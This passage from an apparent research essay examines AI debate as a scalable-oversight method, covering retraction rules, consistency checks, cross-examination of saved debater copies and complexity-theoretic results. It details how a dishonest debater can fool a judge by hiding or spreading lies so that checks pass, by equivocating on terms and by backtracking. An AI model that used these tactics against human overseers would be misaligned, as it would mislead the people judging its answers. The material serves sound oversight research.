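The method is also weak when a conclusion is only narrowly true. If 50 of Alice's 66 papers really support her, she has 16 false entries and a true conclusion, and Bob hits a false entry 24% of the time. With 17 false entries, her conclusion is false and he hits one 26% of the time. The judge would need almost 9,000 debates to tell these two cases apart with 95% reliability, so she would do better to read all 66 papers.

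Running more debates does not remove false entries from the argument. If an honest Alice stays below the threshold, she avoids the consequences of her errors but does not correct them.

### Withdrawing a subclaim

Philosophers of argument have studied when a speaker should be allowed to retract a statement. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, points out that someone who never retracts a statement, even when faced with a good counterargument, is hardly reasonable, but someone who retracts freely leaves the other side with nothing to build on. Krabbe therefore suggests making retraction "just a bit costly".

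In the example of the 99 papers, an honest Alice with six false entries can withdraw all six and still claim 60. Every remaining entry is true, so she has corrected her argument. A dishonest Alice with 17 false entries can withdraw 16 and still claim 50, which is a majority, and the one remaining lie is hard to find.

| Entries withdrawn | Papers still claimed | False entries left, honest Alice | False entries left, dishonest Alice | *ρ* | Bob's chance of picking a lie |
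|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 6 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 8 | 58 | – | 9 | 6.4 | 16% |
| 16 | 50 | – | 1 | 50 | 2% |

A cap of eight withdrawals lets the honest Alice make all her corrections and still leaves the dishonest Alice with nine false entries among the remaining 58. Over three levels like this one, however, the dishonest Alice's withdrawals reduce Bob's chance of reaching a lie from 1 in 59 to 1 in 268.

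Bob could instead check *ρ* again after the withdrawals, since a limit of 6.5 would also stop the dishonest Alice at eight. But a limit of 4 would reject the honest Alice's corrected list, even though it has no errors left. To allow corrections, the rules need a limit loose enough for the smaller majority that remains.

The dishonest Alice in the table knows which of her entries are false. In an obfuscated argument she doesn't, so she can only withdraw entries at random. About 15 of the remaining 58 would still be false, and Bob's chance of picking a false one would stay at 26%.

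#### Withdrawing only when challenged

If Alice can withdraw an entry after Bob challenges it, she doesn't need to know in advance which ones are false. Suppose Bob challenges entries in random order, the debaters examine each one, and Alice can withdraw up to eight that turn out to be false. She loses the debate if a ninth is found. An honest Alice with six false entries is safe. Against a dishonest Alice with 17, Bob needs an average of 3.7 challenges to find the first false entry and 33.5 to find the ninth.

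Even before the ninth withdrawal, the judge should treat each one as evidence about the entries that Bob hasn't challenged yet. If eight of the first 30 papers turn out to be false, about 27% of the whole list is probably false, which would leave only 48 of the 66 papers. A judge who only subtracts the eight would count 58 and probably overestimate the majority. This inference works only if Bob chooses papers at random. If he starts with the weakest ones, the failures will make the rest of the list look worse than it is.

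#### What else has to go

Alice can drop a paper without replacing it because each paper supports her conclusion separately. But when premises support a conclusion only together, a debater who withdraws one of them gives up the whole argument under Krabbe's rules, along with any reasons offered for that premise. So in a conjunctive argument, Alice has to replace any premise she withdraws.

Alice also has to stop using the premise elsewhere. In one of Krabbe's dialogues, Wilma cites an almanac to show that the good skating weather will last, and Bruce replies that the same almanac predicts a storm. When Wilma questions the almanac, Bruce insists that she either accept it or give up her own argument from it. By the same rule, if Alice stops claiming that the town's ledger is complete, she can no longer use either the department table or the quarter table. Otherwise she could drop a false premise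 in one decomposition and keep relying on it in the other.

### Conceding an objection

Under the OpenAI rules of 2019, Alice could concede or challenge each objection. A conceded objection became part of her argument. If she challenged any, the next round was about one of the challenged objections. If she conceded them all, the judge decided the current round assuming that the objections were probably valid.

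Conceding the disputed point works well if the conclusion doesn't depend on it, but may not be enough if two errors cancel out. Suppose Alice correctly says that the town spent 16 million, but puts Roads at 5 million and Parks at 3 million when each spent 4 million. Bob objects to the Roads figure and Alice concedes. Her department figures now add up to only 15 million. To save the argument, she also has to correct the Parks figure, which Bob had no reason to mention.

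The rule can also add errors to an argument. Suppose an honest Alice would win 85% of the time if she challenged a certain objection and 88% of the time if she conceded it. She does better to concede even if the objection is false, and the judge then assumes that it is probably true. Bob also has an incentive to raise speculative objections, since Barnes and colleagues note that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection that has a better chance than that. They were fairly sure that their instructions to the judge about conceded objections were wrong, but they had not found the right ones.

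A dishonest Alice can use concessions to avoid close examination of her weakest point. She concedes it and says it makes little difference. The judge then has to weigh the round as a whole, which is the kind of broad judgment the recursive format was supposed to replace with narrow ones.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions forbid an AI that argues alone before a judge to concede or abandon its assigned statement. The AI could still drop a bad reason for that statement, which is the kind of concession an honest debater needs to make.

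### Going back and restructuring

An honest debater sometimes has to rebuild part of her argument. Barnes and Christiano published an honest argument tree for a question about three icebergs. It has more than 20 nodes, although only one branch reaches a leaf. According to a note beside it, the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to decide node 9, because the tree's author hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotes would be available. The honest debater would have to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and buoyancy in both water and air. Under the 2018 rule that a debater who switches arguments loses, she would have lost despite having the right answer.

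Logicians have studied games in which one player can go back and change a move. *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic* (Coquand, 2026) gives an example in which one player, Eloise, claims that a function *f* has a smallest value. The inputs and values are whole numbers from zero up, and neither player can see the whole function. Suppose *f*(0) = 10, *f*(1) = 8 and *f*(2) = 3.

1. Eloise says that the smallest value is at 0.
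2. Her opponent, Abelard, points to 1, where the value is lower.
3. Eloise goes back and says 1, and Abelard points to 2.
4. Eloise goes back and says 2. If Abelard can't name an input with a lower value, she wins.

Eloise can always win this game, because the values can't keep falling forever. If she couldn't go back and change her answer, she would have to guess correctly the first time. But she may win without finding the smallest value. If *f*(4) is 0 and Abelard never mentions it, she corrects two errors but her last answer is still wrong, even though her claim that a smallest value exists is true.

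#### How a liar can use second chances

Coquand also gives an example, based on work by Sergei Soloviev, in which Eloise can win with a false claim by going back. Eloise claims that some value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, is at least as large as every whole number. This is false because there is always a larger number. She tries the function's values one after another, and each time Abelard has to name a larger number. If he can use only a certain limited class of programs, he eventually fails to do so, and Eloise wins. Coquand concludes that a player with more computing power can lead a weaker one to believe something false.

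A debate has the same danger if Alice can switch to another decomposition whenever one fails. With three tries, her chance of passing a false claim is the same as under the "any one suffices" rule, which accepted nearly half of false claims.

A debater who can return to earlier positions can also try to keep the debate from ever finishing. *Interactive Realizers and Monads* (2010) describes a game with backtracking in which a player loses only if her opponent forces her back to the same position infinitely often. A judge with a deadline could not use that rule. Barnes and colleagues let human debaters replay a debate from an earlier round if one of them gave an unexpected answer about what a statement meant, and relied on good faith to keep a losing debater from doing this repeatedly. A limit on the number of returns would make good faith unnecessary, and a penalty for each return might too.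 Barnes and Christiano used a similar penalty to stop debaters from raising the same question repeatedly.

#### Keeping what Bob has shown

Letting a debater revise a mistaken subclaim is safer if the points Bob has already won stay settled. In the example of the 17 million total, Bob caught Alice on the Q3 figure for Roads. She can now switch from departments to quarters, but she can't change that cell again. Each time Bob catches her, the judge settles another cell, so after at most sixteen defeats Alice has nowhere left to put the extra million. In the Ackermann game, by contrast, each defeat rules out only one of infinitely many answers.

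Krabbe describes a form of dialogue he developed with Douglas Walton that could serve as a model. The main discussion lets people change their minds. If they get stuck on one point, they settle it in a stricter discussion in which neither can take anything back. The loser must accept the result, and can reject it later only by also giving up one of the earlier concessions it was based on. Under this model, Alice could replace a decomposition between rounds of a debate but not change her position while the judge is deciding a challenged subclaim.

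This works less well for independent decompositions. Bob can reuse what he shows about the department table for the quarter table only because both use the same cells. If the second decomposition shares nothing with the first, Bob has to start again.

The judge can still count the first failure against the claim. With even starting odds and the earlier survival rates of 90% for true claims and 20% for false ones, a claim that survives once is 82% likely to be true, but only 36% likely if another, independent decomposition failed first. A second survival after that failure raises the probability to 72%. A judge who forgets failed attempts will therefore be far too confident in an argument that survives on the second try.

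Alice can avoid these penalties by finding her mistakes before the debate starts. The honest prover's guarantee in prover-estimator debate requires only one stable decomposition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to teach her to choose it, because she would lose on average with the unstable ones. So an honest Alice could compare redundant decompositions in private and correct any results that disagree before she presents one. But a dishonest Alice can search the same decompositions for the one most likely to fool the judge, and the record would not show her failed attempts.

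## What do contradictions between sibling subclaims reveal?

An honest Alice can compare her decompositions privately before a debate. Bob and the judge can make similar comparisons openly, using Alice's answers to sibling subclaims (subclaims that support the same claim). A *consistency check* tests whether these answers can all be true together. If they can't, at least one is wrong, so a failed check always detects an error. But it often doesn't locate the error (show which answer is wrong) or correct it (give the right answer).

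### Checking the town's accounts

Suppose Alice's totals for the four departments add up to 17 million, and her totals for the four quarters add up to 16 million. Both sets describe the same spending, so at least one of the eight totals is wrong. But Alice may have overstated any of the departments or understated any of the quarters, and the two sums don't show which.

Suppose she also lists the cells behind each set of totals. The lists agree on fifteen cells, but Roads in Q3 is 2 million in the department list and 1 million in the quarter list. This contradiction shows the judge where the error is, so the judge has to look up only that cell in the ledger. The ledger entry is 1 million, so the department list is wrong.

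Alice can avoid the contradiction by writing 2 million in both lists and raising three totals to match.

| Spending claimed (millions) | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Parks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Roads | 1 | 1 | **2** | 1 | **5** |
| Schools | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Town | 4 | 4 | **5** | 4 | **17** |

Every row and column now adds up, so every check passes.

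The same checks work much better against accidental mistakes. The table has 25 entries and ten sums, one for each row and column. If Alice miscopies a single entry, one row and one column fail to add up. The wrong entry is where they cross, and the mismatch shows how far off it is. The judge can correct it without opening the ledger, as long as she can assume there is only one mistake.

Errors can pass all ten sums only if they change at least four entries, because any row or column with one changed entry needs a second change to balance it. If each entry had an independent 1% chance of being miscopied, four mistakes would fall into such a pattern in fewer than one table in a million. Alice's lie changes exactly four entries in that pattern. An honest Alice can produce the same pattern if she misreads the ledger once and computes all the totals from the wrong figure.

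### Contradictions in logic and in probabilities

The idea extends beyond sums. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing AI systems on questions that people can't grade by checking whether the answers fit a relation that the right answers must satisfy. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the answers is wrong, but nobody can tell in advance which one. Passing such checks doesn't show that a model's answers are right.

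A logical contradiction narrows the search for a false answer more when it involves fewer answers. If Alice accepts "A", "A implies F" and "not F", at least one of the three is false, so a judge who picks one at random has at least a 1 in 3 chance of finding a false one. If it takes forty of her answers together to produce a contradiction, the chance may be as low as 1 in 40.

Two contradictions can locate an error better than one. Suppose Alice gives two sets of three answers, each set contradicts itself, and the sets share only the answer A. Either A is wrong, or each set contains its own error. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a single error in A is about 25 times as likely as a pair of errors elsewhere. This reasoning applies to accidental mistakes, but a dishonest Alice could tell two lies, one in each set, that make a true A look false.

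Probabilities can contradict each other too. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which says that a set of probabilities is *coherent* if and only if nobody can bet against it with a guaranteed profit. In their example, a model predicted the next day's return on a stock, measured in units of its recent variability:

| Event | Stated probability |
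|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. Someone who treats the probabilities as prices can buy the first two bets and sell the third. With a third of a unit on each, the profit is about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

That profit is also the size of the smallest repair. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them coherent, and every repair must change at least one probability by at least 0.011. But this repair changes all three by the same amount because the calculation has no information about which probability is wrong. If only the third is wrong, the repair introduces errors into the other two.

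### Conditioning on earlier answers

An honest debater can also appear to contradict himself if the rules force him to give separate probabilities for connected claims. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this in their 2020 rules. Suppose Alice argues that A and B together refute Bob's answer. Bob has other good reasons for his answer, so he is sure that A and B can't both be true, but he doesn't know which is false. If he gives each a 50% chance, a judge who multiplies the two will think Bob allows a 25% chance that both are true.

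Under the 2020 rule, both debaters answer each of Alice's questions assuming that her answers to the previous ones were right. Bob can then give A a 50% chance of being true and B a 0% chance if A is true. The chance that both are true is 0.5 × 0 = 0, which matches his belief. If exactly one of ten subclaims were false, he would give the first a 90% chance of being true. Assuming each time that the earlier subclaims were true, he would then give the next two 89% and 88%, and the last two 50% and 0%.

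The rules also needed a different scoring method. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and Alice says 99.99%, her figure looks better than Bob's honest 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by how much evidence the outcomes gave for one set of probabilities over the other. On a logarithmic score, Alice's average penalty is 0.184 and Bob's is 0.098, because she receives a much larger penalty in the rare cases when the claim is false.

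Conditioning lets Bob state precisely that there is an error somewhere among Alice's subclaims. It doesn't help him find it.

### A lie without contradictions

The main objection to consistency checks is that a false account can be consistent. In the implication tree with one false leaf hidden among 1,024, for example, Alice claims A, "A implies F" and F, which could all be true together. They conflict only with the fact that F is false, which is the point in dispute.

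Barnes and colleagues give a numerical example in which a lie becomes harder to see at each level. Two debaters have to count how many numbers in a long interval have some property. They can count exactly in short intervals but usually have to estimate for longer ones, and their estimates are right on average but have some random error. In this case both know the true count for the whole interval, and Alice has to defend a figure that is too high by *k*.

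1. Alice estimates the count for each half of the interval. Her two estimates fall short of the total she has to defend by about *k*.
2. She adds half of the shortfall to each estimate. The two figures now add up to her total, and each is too high by *k*/2 on average.
3. Bob knows that the total is wrong, but his own estimates are too rough to show which half is worse. He has to guess.
4. Alice splits the chosen half in the same way, and the average excess shrinks to *k*/4, then *k*/8, and so on.

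Suppose *k* is 16 and it takes twelve halvings to reach an interval short enough to count. After four halvings, Alice's figure is 1 too high on average, which estimation error can easily hide. After twelve, the average excess is 1/256. Counts are whole numbers, so if her estimates add few errors of their own, her final figure is exactly right about 255 times in 256. Her figures also added up at every level, so Bob then loses even though her original total was false.

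A lie about the town's accounts can work the same way. Alice can add 62,500 to every cell instead of adding a million to one cell. Each department's total and each quarter's total then come to 4.25 million, and the town's total comes to 17 million. Anyone with the ledger can disprove any of these figures, but someone who can only estimate a department's quarterly spending to within 100,000 can't disprove the figure in any cell.

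A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post argued that in real disagreements, too, wrong beliefs come in sets, and when one of them causes a contradiction, people use the others to explain it away.

### When Bob knows something separately

Alice's strategy in the counting example depends on Bob having only estimates. But Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters know exact counts for some longer intervals. When Bob knows the exact count for one half of a disputed interval, he can choose the correct half without guessing. In the example with *k* = 16, the excess shrinks to a single miscount per interval after four halvings, so Bob can miss it only in the remaining eight choices. If he knows enough to get five of those right, his chance of reaching an error rises from 1 in 256 to 1 in 8.

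Two overlapping totals can be even more useful. In the earlier table, Alice claims a total of 17 million, and every row and column adds up. Bob hasn't seen the ledger, but he knows that the town spent 16 million in total, including 4 million on Roads and 4 million in Q3. Alice's figures for Roads, Q3 and the grand total are each 1 million too high. If she hasn't understated any cell, the whole excess must be in both the Roads row and the Q3 column. The only cell in both is Roads in Q3, so Bob can direct the judge to it.

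This works under fairly narrow conditions:

- Bob's totals must come from somewhere other than Alice's figures, and must not share her error.
- Alice must not have hidden the error behind an opposite one. She could add a million to Roads in Q1 and to Parks in Q3, then subtract a million from Parks in Q1. Roads, Q3 and the grand total would be too high by the same amounts as before, but the cell where they cross would be correct.
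- The error must be large enough to recognise in that cell. If Alice spreads it evenly, the cell is wrong by only 62,500.
- Alice must not know which totals Bob has, or must be unable to work around them. If both debaters are copies of one model, she probably does know, and can put the extra million in a row and column he can't check.

### Early experiments

Experiments with consistency checks have mostly dealt with mistakes that models make without trying to deceive anyone. Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that scores positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Increasing search eightfold reduced the number of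 failures by only a factor of three to seven. A program designed to search for failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

They then asked two OpenAI models for forecasts. The table gives the share of cases in which the models' answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together.

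| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, asked to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction improved the first kind of consistency but not the other two. These results don't measure how well consistency predicts accuracy, because the chess positions had no agreed right evaluation and the forecast events hadn't happened yet. A third test shows why the two can differ, since a model can be consistent by applying a simple rule that is bad law. GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it to someone with a worse record. Fluri and colleagues suspect that contradictions were rarer here because the model could apply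 simple rules to a few facts.

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used contradictions to correct answers. Its method builds a small tree that resembles a debate. GPT-3 explains why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then does the same for its own explanations. The method keeps only branches that end in a claim the model judges consistently, meaning that it accepts either the claim or its negation and rejects the other. A solver then labels the claims true or false so that the total strength of the broken constraints is as small as possible.

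| Method | Everyday reasoning (Com2Sense) | General knowledge (CSQA 2.0) | Facts about entities (CREAK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.1% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| Vote over many explanations | 61.4% | 60.8% | 70.5% |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5% | 69.5% | 85.2% |

So contradictions can help correct accidental errors, and in these tests they helped more than voting did. On the first test, however, accuracy stopped improving after two levels of explanations. It was 61.3% with one level, 72.5% with two and 72.4% with three. Part of the improvement came from a separate small model that judged whether one statement implied or contradicted another. Without it, accuracy was 65.6%. Explanations for wrong answers could still be convincing, and human raters judged 42% of those the method had accepted to be entirely factual.

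### Do consistent models forecast better?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how consistency relates to accuracy. They applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasters based on eight language models, then compared the violations with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

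| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The best predictor was the rule that links a conditional probability to the probability that both events happen, which also underlies conditioning in debate. The simple check on opposites correlated in the wrong direction on the news questions. Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

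Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. Several of the consistency checks don't require accuracy, since a forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass them.

Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer link between coherence and accuracy when comparing models. They asked 15 models about 14 events for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit from betting against them ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the stake, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Coherence therefore predicted which model was more accurate but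 not by how much. Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

### Does a contradiction point to the wrong answer?

A judge in a debate needs to know which of one debater's answers to distrust, and a ranking of models doesn't help with that. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this with seven recent models. Each model estimated a probability directly and, in separate conversations, estimated the parts from which one can calculate it. One question asked whether a textile plant would close, given conflicting news reports. The right answer was 30.7%. One can also reach it by considering whether one of the newspapers is careful (25.8% likely, with an 11.4% chance of closure) or careless (74.2% likely, with a 37.4% chance):

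0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

In every model, larger gaps between the two estimates went with larger errors in the direct answer (correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The table gives average errors in log-odds. An error of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, and an error of 1.68 is the difference between 50% and 84%. The table leaves out the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which had only two and four large gaps in 130 comparisons.

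| Model | Error of direct answer, small gap | Error of direct answer, large gap | Large gaps where the calculated answer was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.41 | 1.68 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.29 | 0.75 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 28% |

A contradiction was therefore a good warning sign, but it didn't reliably show which answer to keep. A judge who always chose the calculated answer in these cases would have improved on Gemini's direct answers more often than not, but would usually have made Haiku's worse. Across all comparisons, including those with small gaps, the calculated answer was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model.

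Asking a model the same question again helps resolve only some contradictions. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but most of GLM's inconsistency changed when Potash reworded the question, so averaging several answers would reduce it. More of Gemini's inconsistency persisted across all three wordings. Consistent estimates could also be inaccurate. When GPT-6.1 Sol's two estimates nearly matched, its direct answer was still off by 0.25 on average, or about six percentage points near 50%. Some of that error reflects vague questions, which required models to turn words such as "usually" into numbers.

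A contradiction can also make a correct answer look suspect. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test with 350 logic questions, each in several forms, for example with a double negation. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it was consistent across all forms for only 60.3% of the questions. Since it got only 1.1% of the originals wrong, its original answer was correct for at least 97% of the questions where it was inconsistent. A judge who rejected every answer that conflicted with another would mostly have rejected correct ones. Letting the model reason before answering raised its consistency to 85.4%.

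### Consistent mistakes

Some accidental errors produce no contradictions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines cases where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, but consistent errors stay about as common or increase. Four types of error detector struggled to catch these consistent errors. Adding evidence from a second model's internal activity helped considerably, because different models often make different consistent errors. Bob has a similar advantage when he knows a total from a separate source.

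Difficulty can reverse the link between consistency and accuracy. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four AI agents repeated the same tasks many times. When an agent followed at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it followed four or more. But on the hard tasks, automatic scoring marked 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behaviour wrong. About 30% of those 52 answers were right but worded unexpectedly, so more than half of the 61 were still wrong.

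The link also seems weaker or reversed in small models. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the correlation between accuracy and giving the same answer to reworded questions was 0.79 for larger models and −0.51 for smaller ones. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), which used medical questions, Gemma 2 was the most consistent model but the least accurate, with 33% to 43.5% of its answers right.

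A set of answers can even be consistent because it answers a different question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that labels examples without human help by searching for labels that fit together and repairing contradictions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests unsupervised methods like this one on a collection of political statements. Nearly all of them sorted the statements by political leaning rather than by truth, even when the prompt asked which were factually correct. Checking the labels against each other wouldn't reveal this, because sorting by political leaning also produces consistent labels.

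Consistency also depends on whether questions are asked together. Andrews and Sarkar normally asked a model each of their 14 questions in a separate conversation. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 at once, its incoherence nearly disappeared, and what remained was about as much as rounding would produce. A debater who writes all her subclaims together can likewise make them consistent whether or not they are true, so the absence of contradictions gives the judge little reason to believe them.

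## What does questioning isolated copies of a debater add?

Consistency checks compare the answers Alice has already given. They can miss a contradiction if she uses one term in two senses (*equivocation*), because the wording matches across subclaims even though the meaning changes.

Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem in a debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the space it takes up below the waterline) increases, so the water spills over. Whether each of the argument's two subclaims is true depends on what "the iceberg" includes.

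| Meaning of "the iceberg" | "The iceberg's displacement increases" | "If it increases, the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | True | False |
| The ice and the air inside it | False | True |

Neither meaning makes both subclaims true, but in a single-path debate Bob can challenge only one subclaim. If he disputes that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant only the ice. If he disputes that the water spills over, she says she meant the ice and the air. Either way, the judge sees a true statement and Alice wins.

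"Displacement" had too many possible meanings for the debaters to settle which one Alice intended within the limit of 250 characters per argument. It could refer to the volume of ice under water or to the volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and it could also include displaced air. With only two possible meanings, Bob could have asked Alice which one she intended. Complaining that she had changed her meaning sometimes worked, but not reliably. The judge couldn't just rule against whoever used an ambiguous term, because honest debaters use ambiguous terms too.

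Judging more leaves won't necessarily expose an argument that defines a term differently in different subclaims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* compares debate with an ideal but infeasible process in which judges decide every leaf of the complete tree. Even that process might accept such an argument, since each judge looks at one leaf at a time.

Equivocation can also make two decompositions look redundant when they aren't. Suppose Alice's department table counts the bills the town received, and her quarter table counts the bills it paid. Both may correctly add up to 17 million, but they support different claims about what the town "spent".

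### Saving a copy and questioning it

Cross-examination is meant to stop Alice from choosing a meaning after she learns where Bob will attack. Under the 2019 rules, it works as follows:

1. Bob picks something that Alice wrote earlier and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of Alice, saved right after she wrote that text, answers in at most 200 characters. The copy hasn't seen anything that happened later, so it doesn't know which subclaim Bob has challenged.
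3. Bob can repeat the question about ten times, each time to a fresh copy.
4. He picks one answer and quotes it to the judge in place of an argument.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchange that Bob quotes. Saving a copy is easy with a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) suggests running several copies of the model, or questioning the same model after removing the debate's earlier messages from its input.

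In the iceberg debate, Bob can ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. His next move depends on the usual answer:

- If it covers only the ice, he challenges the step from displacement to spilling. More ice under water doesn't mean that the iceberg displaces more water in total.
- If it covers the ice and the air, he challenges the claim that the displacement increases. The air escapes instead of sinking lower.
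- If the copy refuses to answer or rejects both options, he rephrases the question. If the copy keeps evading, he quotes it to show the judge that Alice is being unhelpful.

If Alice later switches to the other meaning, Bob can quote the copy's answer to the judge as evidence of dishonesty. If she keeps to the copy's meaning, Bob knows which subclaim is false.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three of them are at most 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but she has counted 5 twice and Bob can attack the addition. If it excludes 5, the addition is valid, but the only prime in the upper interval is 7 and Bob can attack the count. Once a copy of Alice has told Bob which meaning she intends, he knows whether to attack the addition or the count.

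Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but gave no success rates. People can't save copies of themselves, so the team had to approximate it. One version, which they hadn't tested, uses teams of two. Alice's partner leaves the room. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her partner sees the debate only up to the disputed text and answers the same question as Alice. Bob's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and Bob's team wins if his partner correctly guesses which answer came from outside the room. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should challenge whether or not it suspects anything.

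### From PSPACE to NEXP

Computer scientists describe the power of a debate protocol by the class of questions it answers correctly when both debaters play perfectly. As *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains, this means the judge can trust the answer if she knows both played perfectly. She may still be unable to check the answer herself.

Ordinary debate can decide the questions in *PSPACE*, which are those a computer can answer, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Debate can't decide any others, because a computer can work out who wins by trying every possible continuation in turn. This takes only about as much memory as one transcript, which has to be short enough for the judge to read.

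With cross-examination, debate can decide the questions in *NEXP*. These are yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, which is too long to fit in a transcript. NEXP contains PSPACE and is very probably larger.

#### Committing to a record that nobody writes down

To see where the extra power comes from, suppose a computation has 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) steps, and fully describing the *state* of the computer's memory at any one step takes a million bits. Alice claims a false final result.

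In an ordinary debate, Alice describes the states at the start, the middle and the end, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. Her descriptions have to be vague, because the judge can't read a million bits. Bob can cope with this in the first round, because only one middle state follows from the start, and it differs in at least one bit from any state that leads to Alice's result. He asks her for such a bit and then knows which half to dispute. After another round or two, however, all three states in the disputed stretch are vague. Alice can then interpret the middle one to fit whichever half Bob disputes, and there are far too many possible interpretations for him to rule out.

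Now suppose Bob can question copies saved at the start of the debate, asking them for any single bit of any state. If the copies give one answer to each question more than half the time, their usual answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody has written it down. The record leads to a false result, so at least one step in it must be wrong. Bob halves the disputed part of the computation twenty times, each time keeping a half that contains a wrong step, until the dispute is about a single step. That step depends on only a few bits, which the judge can read.

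Alice can still try to avoid being caught by changing one of these bits at the last moment. Bob then asks the saved copies for that bit. Each copy has a more than 50% chance of contradicting her, so the chance that none of ten copies does is below 1 in 1,024. Asking repeatedly also reveals copies that answer at random. If they say "one" 70% of the time and "zero" 30%, ten answers will include both 97% of the time.

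#### What the proof assumes

This argument requires Bob to find one wrong step in an exponentially long computation, so the proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* concluded that real machines could not play the perfect strategies that such proofs describe, so the proofs alone would not show that real systems are safe. Another commenter replied that knowing what would happen with perfect play is still useful, just as people trust learning algorithms more when they provably work with unlimited data and computing power.

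Bob also has to know how Alice's copies would answer questions that he never asks. Barnes and colleagues assumed he would, because the two debaters are copies of one model. But a commenter objected that even identical models may learn different things during a debate, because each does better by spending its time on its own side. Similarly, two equally able people solving different puzzles won't know each other's solutions. Someone replied with the suggestion that the debaters share their internal activity as well as their trained weights, so that both sides draw on the same thinking.

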